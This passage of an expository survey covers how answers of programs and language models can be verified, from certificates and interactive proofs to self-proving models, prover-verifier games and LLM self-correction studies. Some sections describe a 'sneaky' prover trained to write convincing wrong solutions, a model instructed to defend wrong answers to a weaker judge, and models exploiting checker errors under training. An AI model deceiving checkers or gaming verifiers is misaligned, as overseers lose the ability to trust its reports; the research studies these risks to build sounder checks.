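The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences traded that day. For 100 sentences, there are about 10^30 combinations. The algorithm also cannot focus on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors are not meant for practical use, and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal whose basic ideas are now common in machine learning.

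### Trust in actions

An agent can predict its own actions accurately and still want to change them. Suppose a machine runs a copy of an agent's original code to predict whether it will choose left or right, and pays $1 only if the agent chooses the other direction. If the agent keeps its code, it gets nothing. An agent that accurately predicts its own choice therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to choose the other direction.

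Demski and colleagues exclude cases like this by assuming that the environment is fair, meaning that an agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it decides. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. They also require that the agent be able to act without knowing in advance what it will choose later. An agent that fixed all its choices in one calculation would have no reason to modify itself, but it would have to do all its thinking at the start.

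Agents that make each choice separately can fail to coordinate with themselves. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives more than a 2/3 probability to having chosen red the first time, red is the better second choice, even though choosing green both times would earn more.

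Their main theorem states that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. One assumption is that a modification can change only one other choice and cannot force further modifications. The other four each support a step of the proof:

1. *Fairness:* modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as only pretending to, if its other choice would in any case be the one that the modification forces. So the modification is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions.
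2. *Faith in its own calculation:* the agent expects at least as much if its other choice is "whatever the calculation of the best pair gives" as it would if it knew the specific action.
3. *Coordination:* the agent is certain that its ordinary rule, applied to the other choice alone, gives the same action as the calculation of the best pair.
4. *Knowledge of its decision procedure:* the agent is certain that it will follow its ordinary rule. So some action without modification is worth at least as much as the modification.

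Demski and colleagues consider the second assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The third assumption simply stipulates that problems like the one with the buttons don't arise. The proof also relies on the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and logical induction has theorems about these.

However, logical induction does not yet provide everything such an agent needs. An updateless agent relies on its initial probabilities, but an inductor's early prices can be almost anything. In addition, the inductor has priced only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. The agent therefore lacks reliable probabilities for its own complete states of belief, and it would need those probabilities to plan for each state. Demski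 and colleagues report that earlier work with Martín Soto combined the two theories but did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that additional conditions on the inductor would be enough.

Small errors can also add up over a long plan. If a plan made on day n has n steps and an error of 1/n in each, each error tends to 0 as n grows, but the total stays at 1. An agent also gets no evidence about actions it never takes, so a mistaken belief may keep it from trying a good one. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses this by requiring an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and to follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove correct. The theory also covers environments that contain descriptions of the agent. Such testing suits recurring decisions, but it offers no protection when a single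 bad test does irreversible damage.

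## Programs and models that attach a checkable proof to each answer

Someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct may not need to see any of the run that produced it. Suppose a program returns 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. It also returns an equation:

> 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071

This equation and two divisions prove the answer:

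1. 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21, so 21 divides both numbers.
2. Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, which is 21. So no common divisor is larger than 21.

The proof is equally good whether the program used Euclid's algorithm, looked the numbers up in a table or guessed, and the soundness error is 0. Both the divisions and the equation are necessary. A program that wrongly answers 7 passes the divisions but cannot supply an equation, because any sum of integer multiples of 462 and 1071 is a multiple of 21. A program that answers 42 can supply 42 = 14 × 462 − 6 × 1071, but it fails the divisions because 42 does not divide 1071.

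Prime numbers need a different certificate, because they have no factor pair like 59 × 61. Vaughan Pratt found one in 1975. For 3,593, it consists of the factorisation 3,592 = 2³ × 449 and the number 3. The checker divides powers of 3 by 3,593. The remainder is 1 for 3^3592 but not for 3^1796 or 3^8, whose exponents are 3,592 divided by its prime factors, 2 and 449. So the powers of 3 leave 3,592 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 3,593. These are all the numbers from 1 to 3,592, so 3,593 is prime. Repeated squaring makes the powers quick to compute, and a smaller certificate shows that 449 is prime.

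### Checking a matrix product at random

A checker that tolerates a small chance of accepting a wrong answer can sometimes do without a certificate. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. In a check that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, computes A(Br), and compares it with Cr. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

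For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. It also rejects C if r is (1, 1). If r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the checker multiplies the wrong entry by 0 and misses the error.

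Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the general argument in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. Changing the kth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of (AB − C)r by that nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices makes the jth entry zero. A wrong C therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

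Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications, while the usual way of multiplying the matrices takes n³. If n is 1,000, 20 trials take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. The checker has to choose its vectors after the program has committed to C, because a program that knew them in advance could return a wrong matrix that passes all 20 trials.

### Program checkers and certifying algorithms

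Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of program checking in 1989. Their checker receives a program P and an input, and it may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, the checker must accept if P is correct on every input and report a bug if P's answer on the given input is wrong. Blum and Kannan also want the checker's own work to take less time than computing the answer, so that it cannot simply repeat the computation and its mistakes.

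One of their examples is a program P that decides whether two networks of points and lines, G and H, are the same up to relabelling. Suppose P says they differ. The checker tosses a coin, takes G on heads and H on tails, shuffles the labels, and asks P whether the result matches G. If G and H differ, a correct P says yes on heads and no on tails. If they are the same, the shuffled network gives no information about the coin toss, so P's answer matches the toss only half the time. The checker can therefore use P's answers about the shuffled networks to detect that its original answer was wrong.

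Blum and Kannan's checker takes the program P as it is, but Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer ask programmers to write certifying algorithms, which return a certificate with every output. In a 2011 survey they argued that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. Mehlhorn's group had learned this from its own software library, LEDA. The library's first program for testing whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly rejected one that could. The later version returns a drawing plan if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it returns the location of one of two small patterns, at least one of which appears in every network that can't be drawn this way. A user can check either certificate without understanding the much more complicated algorithm that produced it.

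### Interactive proofs

In a Freivalds trial, the checker asks one random question. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, in which a checker with limited time questions a more powerful and possibly dishonest prover over many rounds. The sum-check protocol, from around 1990, shows what the extra rounds achieve. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = x + 2xy adds up to 4 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

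1. The prover adds up g over both values of y but leaves x open, and sends the result, 4x.
2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and confirms that the values, 0 and 4, add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 30. The prover now has to show that g(30, 0) + g(30, 1) equals 4 × 30.
4. They treat y in the same way. At the end, the checker computes a single value of g itself.

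A prover who claims a total of 5 must send a different line in step 1, because 4x fails step 2. Two different lines agree for at most one value of x, so with probability at least 100/101 the prover must then defend another false claim, about a smaller sum. Over both rounds, the soundness error is at most 2/101, and a larger prime makes it negligible. A sum over 40 variables has about a trillion terms, but the checker needs only 40 rounds.

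Adi Shamir used this technique to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares protocols by the problems whose answers they can verify. One prover can handle problems that have short certificates by sending a single message, and all the problems in Shamir's larger class through a longer exchange with the checker. Two provers who cannot communicate with each other can handle even more problems, because the checker can check their answers against each other.

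Such a proof is useful in practice only if an honest prover can produce it. In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave protocols for a large class of computations that can be split among many processors. The prover needs polynomial time, and the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

### Proofs that a network produced an output

A neural network's run is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits these protocols. The company that runs the network first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that it cannot later match to different weights. It then proves that the network with these weights gives a particular output on a particular input. The company replaces the checker's random choices with the output of a cryptographic function applied to the messages so far, so the proof becomes a file and needs no live exchange. The guarantee then holds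 only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call such proofs succinct because the file is far smaller than the execution trace.

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary pass takes about a second on similar hardware, so producing the proof takes hundreds of times as long as the run itself. The proof covers a rounded version of the network, because the proof system works with whole numbers.

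A proof of this kind covers every step of the trace, although the checker sees none of them. But it certifies only that the network produced the output. The program that prints "no" for every number could come with a valid proof that it printed "no" for 3,593, even though 3,593 is prime. The proof is useful to a customer who suspects that a company has substituted a cheaper model for the one advertised, but the customer needs a certificate for the answer itself to know whether it is right.

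### Self-Proving Models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train language models to supply such certificates. They start from a task with one correct answer per input and a hand-written checker V with soundness error s. The model first gives an answer and then replies to V's questions. Its verifiability is defined as follows:

> verifiability = the probability that V accepts, for an input drawn from a given distribution and an answer drawn from the model

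A model is β-Self-Proving if its verifiability is at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

The definition requires V to be sound for every input and every model, including one trained to deceive it. It requires verifiability only on average, so a Self-Proving Model may fail to prove its answer to any particular question. A benchmark score shows only how often the model is right. If V accepts an answer, the user also knows that this answer is right, up to the soundness error.

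Amit and colleagues propose two training methods:

- **Transcript Learning** uses records of conversations in which V accepted an honest prover. The model learns to reproduce the prover's side, one token at a time. This raises the probability of matching the honest prover, which is never higher than the verifiability.
- **Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback** needs no such records. The model writes its own answers and proofs, V checks them, and training reinforces the attempts that V accepts. The model must already succeed sometimes, so Amit and colleagues start it with Transcript Learning.

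"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" proves that Transcript Learning works under simplifying assumptions that real networks do not satisfy. The paper's bound on the number of examples needed grows with the square of the proof's length, so halving the length cuts the bound to a quarter.

In their experiment, a small transformer with 6.3 million weights computes greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. The certificate is the pair of multipliers from the opening example, 7 and −3 for 462 and 1071. A third version of the model also learned to write out some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm before the certificate. The results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers were:

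| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The paper's running text gives 79.3% instead of 78.3%. The run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while the runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each.

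Learning to prove answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Rejection is weak evidence of a mistake. After plain Transcript Learning, V rejected 39.7% of the answers, and about 97% of those were correct. Models trained with a limited number of intermediate steps also proved answers for some pairs that require more steps than the limit, so they had learned more than how to write out Euclid's algorithm.

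An ordinary program computes these divisors and multipliers without error, so the experiment demonstrates a method but solves no practical problem. Each task also needs its own checker and, so far, its own model. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train reasoning models, as an implementation of their second method. But that training often only compares final answers with known ones, which makes correct answers more frequent without giving the user a proof to check.

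### Certifying an average

A certificate for one answer doesn't show how well the model will answer the next question. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how a model's owner can prove a claim about its average performance to an auditor. If the owner claims 90% accuracy, an auditor working without help has to mark about 10,000 answers to detect an exaggeration of one percentage point.

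In the simplest protocol, the auditor picks the questions, the owner marks all the answers, and the auditor re-marks a random few. If the owner's reported score is too high by one percentage point, at least 1% of the marks are false, and the chance that 300 random re-marks miss all of them is at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. For the auditor to detect an overstatement of size g, the owner marks about 1/g² answers and the auditor re-marks only some multiple of 1/g. If the questions come from real use, the auditor still has to collect all 1/g² of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol avoids this. The owner must leave the model unchanged once the auditor has picked the questions.

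The two sides may disagree about what counts as a good answer, for instance when judging whether a reply is harmful. If their scores differ by κ on average, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With a gap of 5 points, a disagreement of 2 leaves only 1 point, and the protocols guarantee nothing once the disagreement reaches 2.5.

### Training the checker as well

Nobody can write a checker by hand for most questions put to language models. Prover-verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, train the checker together with the prover. In the version that Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied to mathematics in 2024, a helpful prover writes convincing solutions with correct answers, a sneaky prover writes convincing solutions with wrong ones, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell them apart. This training pushes the helpful prover towards solutions that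 a weak reader can follow.

This training lowers accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites Kirchner and colleagues' result that the model trained this way solved 60% of a set of grade-school problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by splitting the job. A solver model learns only to get answers right. A translator then rewrites each solution in checkable form, and training penalises it for changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0%, the solver and translator together 56.9%, and a model trained with the ordinary game 22.3%. The models were small by current standards, with Llama 2 as both solver and translator. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions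 easier to check. They acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof.

The translator's text justifies the answer but need not match how the solver found it. A trained verifier also lacks the guarantee that V has in a Self-Proving Model. In theory, the game ends with a verifier that rejects every false proof, but in practice the only false proofs it has trained on are those the sneaky model produced. Hammond and Adam-Day also give an example in which a stable outcome of Anil and colleagues' version of the game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

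### A person as the checker

The theorems about interactive proofs assume that the checker never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic for a person. Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes on both sides. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

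The review starts with an evidence value of 1. Each passed check divides it by 1 − c(1 − q), and a failed check ends the review. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 20. If the claim is false, the value does not grow on average, whatever the language model replies, so the probability of accepting it is at most 1/20, or 5%. But every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the person may make a mistake or the model may give an inadequate reply.

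Zhang and colleagues apply this to a product of two 20 × 20 matrices. They want the person to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. If the person multiplies the matrices directly, one mistake can spoil the result, and the guarantees are 6.2% and 93.8%, which misses the first target. Five Freivalds trials meet both targets, with guarantees of 3.3% and 91.1%. Four trials accept too many wrong products, and six reject too many correct ones. These calculations assume a level of human reliability that nobody has measured.

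Other reviews require too many checks to be practical. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1/100 chance of finding it. With c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Checking every requirement once would be better, although this also requires care.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model questioned the first without prescribed checks. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of those answers. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18. On a harder set of questions, Haiku's acceptance was no sign that an answer was right, since it accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and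 25% of its correct ones.

### Lean proofs and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have proof checkers that work for nearly all of mathematics. One is Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

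If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Outsiders can confirm this on their own computers without access to the model. They should also check which axioms the proof uses, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. A built-in command lists the axioms and reveals such gaps.

It is harder to establish that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and Zhang and colleagues warn that checking a formal object does not show this. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a reader expects. The release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. A formal version of such a statement depends on a long chain of definitions, and if one of them is wrong, a valid proof could establish a different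 theorem. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but can skip the proof.

OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to read those arguments in full, and a referee may overlook a gap. The formalised results are evidence about the others only if the two groups are similar, and the easier results may have been formalised first. Lean also does not certify that a theorem is new or interesting, or that the manuscript describes how the model found it.

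### The regress of verifiers

A checker is also a program, so it can contain errors. Checking it with another program leads to an infinite regress, because that program would need checking too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses a common proposal for ending this regress, a verifier that verifies itself. But an error in such a verifier could make it wrongly confirm its own correctness, just as an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency.

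A small checker greatly reduces what people have to take on trust, although the checker itself still needs checking. The checker for the greatest common divisor does two multiplications, a subtraction and two divisions, which a person can repeat by hand. Lean's kernel is several thousand lines of code, but experts can read it, whereas nobody can check a large language model by reading its weights. The same kernel checks every theorem, whichever model wrote the proof, so people do not have to examine it again for each new model. Several programmers have written independent checkers for Lean proofs, and a false proof would have to get past all of them.

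Logicians can also prove that a checker is correct, but Gödel's second theorem limits what such a proof can establish. In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to study its own logic and kernel. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that makes it stronger. Anyone who doubts the original logic has more reason to doubt the stronger one. The proof is still valuable as a check against programming errors, which are far more likely than an inconsistency in a logic that mathematicians have used for decades.

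Training a model with a proof checker can make a rare error in the checker matter more. A person who writes honest proofs may never trigger the error, but the model is rewarded for anything the checker accepts. If it happens to produce a false proof that exploits the error, training will make it produce more of them.

### Answers without a short certificate

For some questions, one answer has a short proof but the opposite answer has no known short proof. If a delivery company asks whether a route through 1,000 towns can be shorter than 20,000 kilometres, any route that short proves the answer is yes. Nobody knows how to give a short proof of "no" in every case, and most complexity theorists believe it is impossible. Similarly, a finished run proves that a program halts, but no method of proof covers every program that runs forever.

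A certificate may also be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are divided into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers a, b and c for which a² + b² = c². A program can check their 200-terabyte proof, which is too long for a person to read.

Many everyday questions lack a certificate for a different reason: no exact rule determines which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues' method excludes creative work, personal preferences, contested judgements and claims for which the evidence is unavailable. A forecast, a diagnosis from an ambiguous scan and a summary of a novel raise similar problems. For such questions, a language model can offer only its own judgement of its answer.

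## A language model that checks its own answers

When a question has no hand-written checker, a user can still ask the model whether its answer is right. In the simplest self-verification experiment, the model answers a question, and a new prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for a verdict. In self-correction, the model also writes a new answer if it rejects the first. The model has no calculator, search engine or known solution to consult, and it gets no feedback on whether it was right. Its verdict therefore comes without a certificate, and the only evidence for it is the model's track record.

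### Why checking could be easier than answering

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, use equations to explain the usual reason for optimism about self-checking. Solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes some work, but it is easy to substitute 3 and see that it fits. They point out that many questions about images are not easier to check than to answer. To check its answer that an X-ray shows fluid in the left lung, a model has to look for the fluid, which was the original task.

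The advantage also disappears if the check repeats the mistake behind the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then works out each question again, and accepts its first answer if the two attempts agree. The second attempt also gets 80 questions right, but it matters which ones it gets wrong:

| Questions that the second attempt gets wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
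|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of the 20 that the first got wrong, and 16 others | 64 | at most 4 | at least 94% |
| 16 of the same 20, with the same mistakes, and 4 others | 76 | 16 | 83% |
| the same 20, with the same mistakes | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The top row shows what we would expect if the two attempts made their mistakes independently. In the bottom row, the second attempt is just as accurate, but the model accepts every answer, so the user learns nothing from the check.

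Jie Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning, and Stechly and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues summarise both papers in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) as showing that models without outside feedback struggle to verify their reasoning and often make their answers worse by revising them.

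### Accepting one's own wrong answers

Jin and colleagues tested six models that read images and text on five sets of questions about medical images. Most of the models had 4 to 8 billion weights. Each model answered a question and then judged its answer in a new conversation that included the image. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Overall, 48.5% of the verdicts were wrong, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

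A lenient checker accepts many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To separate leniency from a bias towards a model's own errors, Jin and colleagues had six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers, without naming the model that wrote each one. Their analysis controlled for how lenient each model was and how easy its mistakes were to accept. All six still accepted their own mistakes more readily, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. For a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, those ratios correspond to accepting from 70% to about 90% of its own.

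Shared errors are the most likely cause. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they made the same or a compatible mistake in 79.0% of the cases they had first got wrong, much as in the middle row of the table. Many verdicts also depended little on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one, 66.4% of the mistaken acceptances and 70.4% of the correct ones remained.

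The same models did better when the check asked something narrower:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as which side the fluid is on.
3. In a fresh conversation, it answers that question without seeing either of the earlier answers.
4. It compares this observation with both answers, in random order, and keeps the first answer only if the observation supports it.

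The narrower check reduced the share of wrong answers that the models accepted from just over 70% to about 40%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers, rose from about 56% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds. With ordinary verdicts, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the narrower check, it ended at 41.3%, so the check prevented the decline but led to almost no net improvement.

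### Repeated correction

Revising an answer is risky because the model may reject a correct one. Samanta and colleagues studied this in eight models with 3 to 120 billion weights, on questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. The model writes a solution in separate steps and judges the result. If it rejects the solution, it names the first wrong step, returns to the step before it and continues from there.

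With a single verdict, the model caught 68.3% of its wrong answers and accepted 66.9% of its right ones. When it corrected its answers repeatedly, it changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and 6.2% of the initially wrong answers to right ones. These percentages refer to different groups, so the net effect depends on how many answers were right at the start. At these rates, a model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 loses about 9 and gains 1, while one that starts with 20 loses about 2 and gains 5. Samanta and colleagues conclude that correction breaks more answers than it fixes, but that is true only if the model initially gets more than about 36% of the questions right.

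Taking more votes didn't help. When the model gave nine verdicts and revised its answer only if all nine were negative, it changed 6.0% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones. When one negative verdict was enough, it changed 21.4% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 8.1% of the wrong ones. Voting made the check stricter or more lenient without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as we would expect if the nine verdicts shared the same mistakes.

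A simple safeguard worked better. It restored the original answer when the model rejected a solution but could not find a wrong step in it, or when the model ran out of rounds. In the first case, 51.3% of the initially right answers had become wrong, and in the second, 77.4% had. The safeguard produced a net gain in nearly every round.

Samanta and colleagues also replaced the model's verdict with a perfect judge, and accuracy rose by 20 to 40%. This suggests that the models have more trouble detecting errors than fixing them. But with a perfect judge, the model gets several attempts at each wrong answer and keeps every right one. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have benefited from sampling again.

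### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because nothing triggers a correction. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. The only difference is the marker that shows whose turn it is. Tsui defines the blind spot as follows:

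> blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, it shrank by 89.3%.

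Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary training conversations, the typical reply contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while typical texts written by reasoning models contain between 30 and 170. Training one small model on 5,306 of these reasoning texts reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models have almost no blind spot.

The turn marker also affects the model's activations. Tsui found a direction in them that distinguishes an error in the model's reply from the same error in the user's message. Shifting the activations of two small models towards the "user" side made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. "Wait" hardly moves the activations along this direction, so it must work some other way.

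Tsui had written these errors into the models' replies, so Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could therefore have corrected at least that share of their own mistakes. The experiment cannot show whether they knew enough to correct the rest, so the blind spot may explain only a small share of real mistakes.

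Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. They treat an error as a disturbance that passes from one token to the next, and combine the effects of all the steps in one matrix. Its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether the disturbance eventually grows or dies out. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" removes it when the word's relative effect on the activations, κ, satisfies this condition:

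> κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory has serious problems. If ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. Yet Tsui found that "But" and "However" work less well than "Wait". The theory also assumes that the residual stream at each position is the previous position's stream plus an update, but in a transformer each position's stream starts from its own token's vector. Petrova and Vejsiu also report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models, but their figures for the individual models, 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, average 36%. Tsui's explanation from training data has much better support.

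### What confidence signals have access to

A model could still check its own answers if something in the run distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such signals in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, judged each answer and then answered again.

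The model got 75.5% of the questions right at first. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. So out of every 100 answers, it rejected about 9, of which 8 were wrong, and accepted about 17 wrong ones. A rejection was good evidence of a mistake, but an acceptance raised the probability that the answer was right only from 75.5% to about 82%. On the second attempt, the model got 79.2% right. The model always picked its most probable token, so the improvement did not come from random sampling.

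Researchers use several signals to estimate whether an answer is right, and each draws on different information:

| Signal | Information it draws on |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The network's state as it chose each token of the answer |
| Stated confidence | The question, the finished answer and the stored activations for both |
| Activations just after the answer | The question and the finished answer, before any request to check it |
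| Agreement between runs | Only the final answers of several runs |

Token probabilities come from the process that chose the answer, so they necessarily favour it. A signal computed after the answer can reflect how well the whole answer fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues liken this to recognition, as when a person cannot recall a name but can tell that a suggested name is wrong.

They then tested which signals predicted the model's verdicts on its wrong answers. They scored each signal by how often it correctly ranked an error that the model accepted against one that it rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. Token probabilities scored 0.48 and stated confidence 0.74. A simple classifier applied to the activations just after the answer scored about 0.9 or higher, depending on the analysis. The activations therefore contain information about errors that is missing from the stated confidence.

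These high scores are for predicting the model's own verdict. Token probabilities scored 0.76 and stated confidence 0.74 at predicting whether the first answer was right. When the model changed a wrong answer, the classifier scored only 0.61 at predicting whether the new answer was right, although the other signals did no better than chance. The classifier also needs the model's activations and labelled training examples, which an ordinary user does not have.

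Agreement between runs can be misleading when the runs share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a test in which Claude models answered 48 graduate-level science questions ten times each. The self-consistency of Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.94, where 1 means that all ten answers were the same, but its most common answer was right on only 58% of the questions. Even when its consistency was at least 0.8, 36% of its answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. With so few questions, the ranking of the two models is uncertain, but the gap between Opus's consistency and its accuracy is large.

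### Training a model to check itself

Verdicts improve when training rewards accurate ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models in two ways. One version practised solving mathematics problems, and the other practised only judging its own solutions. They then tested how often each version correctly judged solutions by another model:

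| Model size | Before training | After practice in solving | After practice in judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion weights | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion weights | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models that learn to solve problems do not get correspondingly better at checking answers. That fits the two smaller models better than the largest, whose checking improved almost as much from practice in solving as from practice in checking. Practice in checking also taught the models to solve problems. On six mathematics tests, the largest model averaged 38.4% after practice in checking and 38.9% after practice in solving, and its solutions were about a quarter as long.

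The training labels came from known answers. When the model later judges a new answer, it has no such outside signal, but the labels have shaped the weights it uses to judge.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied this approach to proofs in ordinary language, which a program like Lean's kernel cannot check. Before the training, their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws. The training had three parts:

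1. Mathematicians gave proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had fatal errors. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.
2. A verifier can predict the right score and still invent the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws were real.
3. A generator learned to write a proof followed by a review of it, with its own score for the proof.

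The generator's reward, if it keeps to the required format, is:

> 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the generator's own score) × (quality of its review)

If a proof deserves 0, the generator earns up to 0.24 for acknowledging this in its review and nothing for calling the proof complete. The maximum of 1 requires a complete proof and an accurate review. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models replaced the mathematicians' scores.

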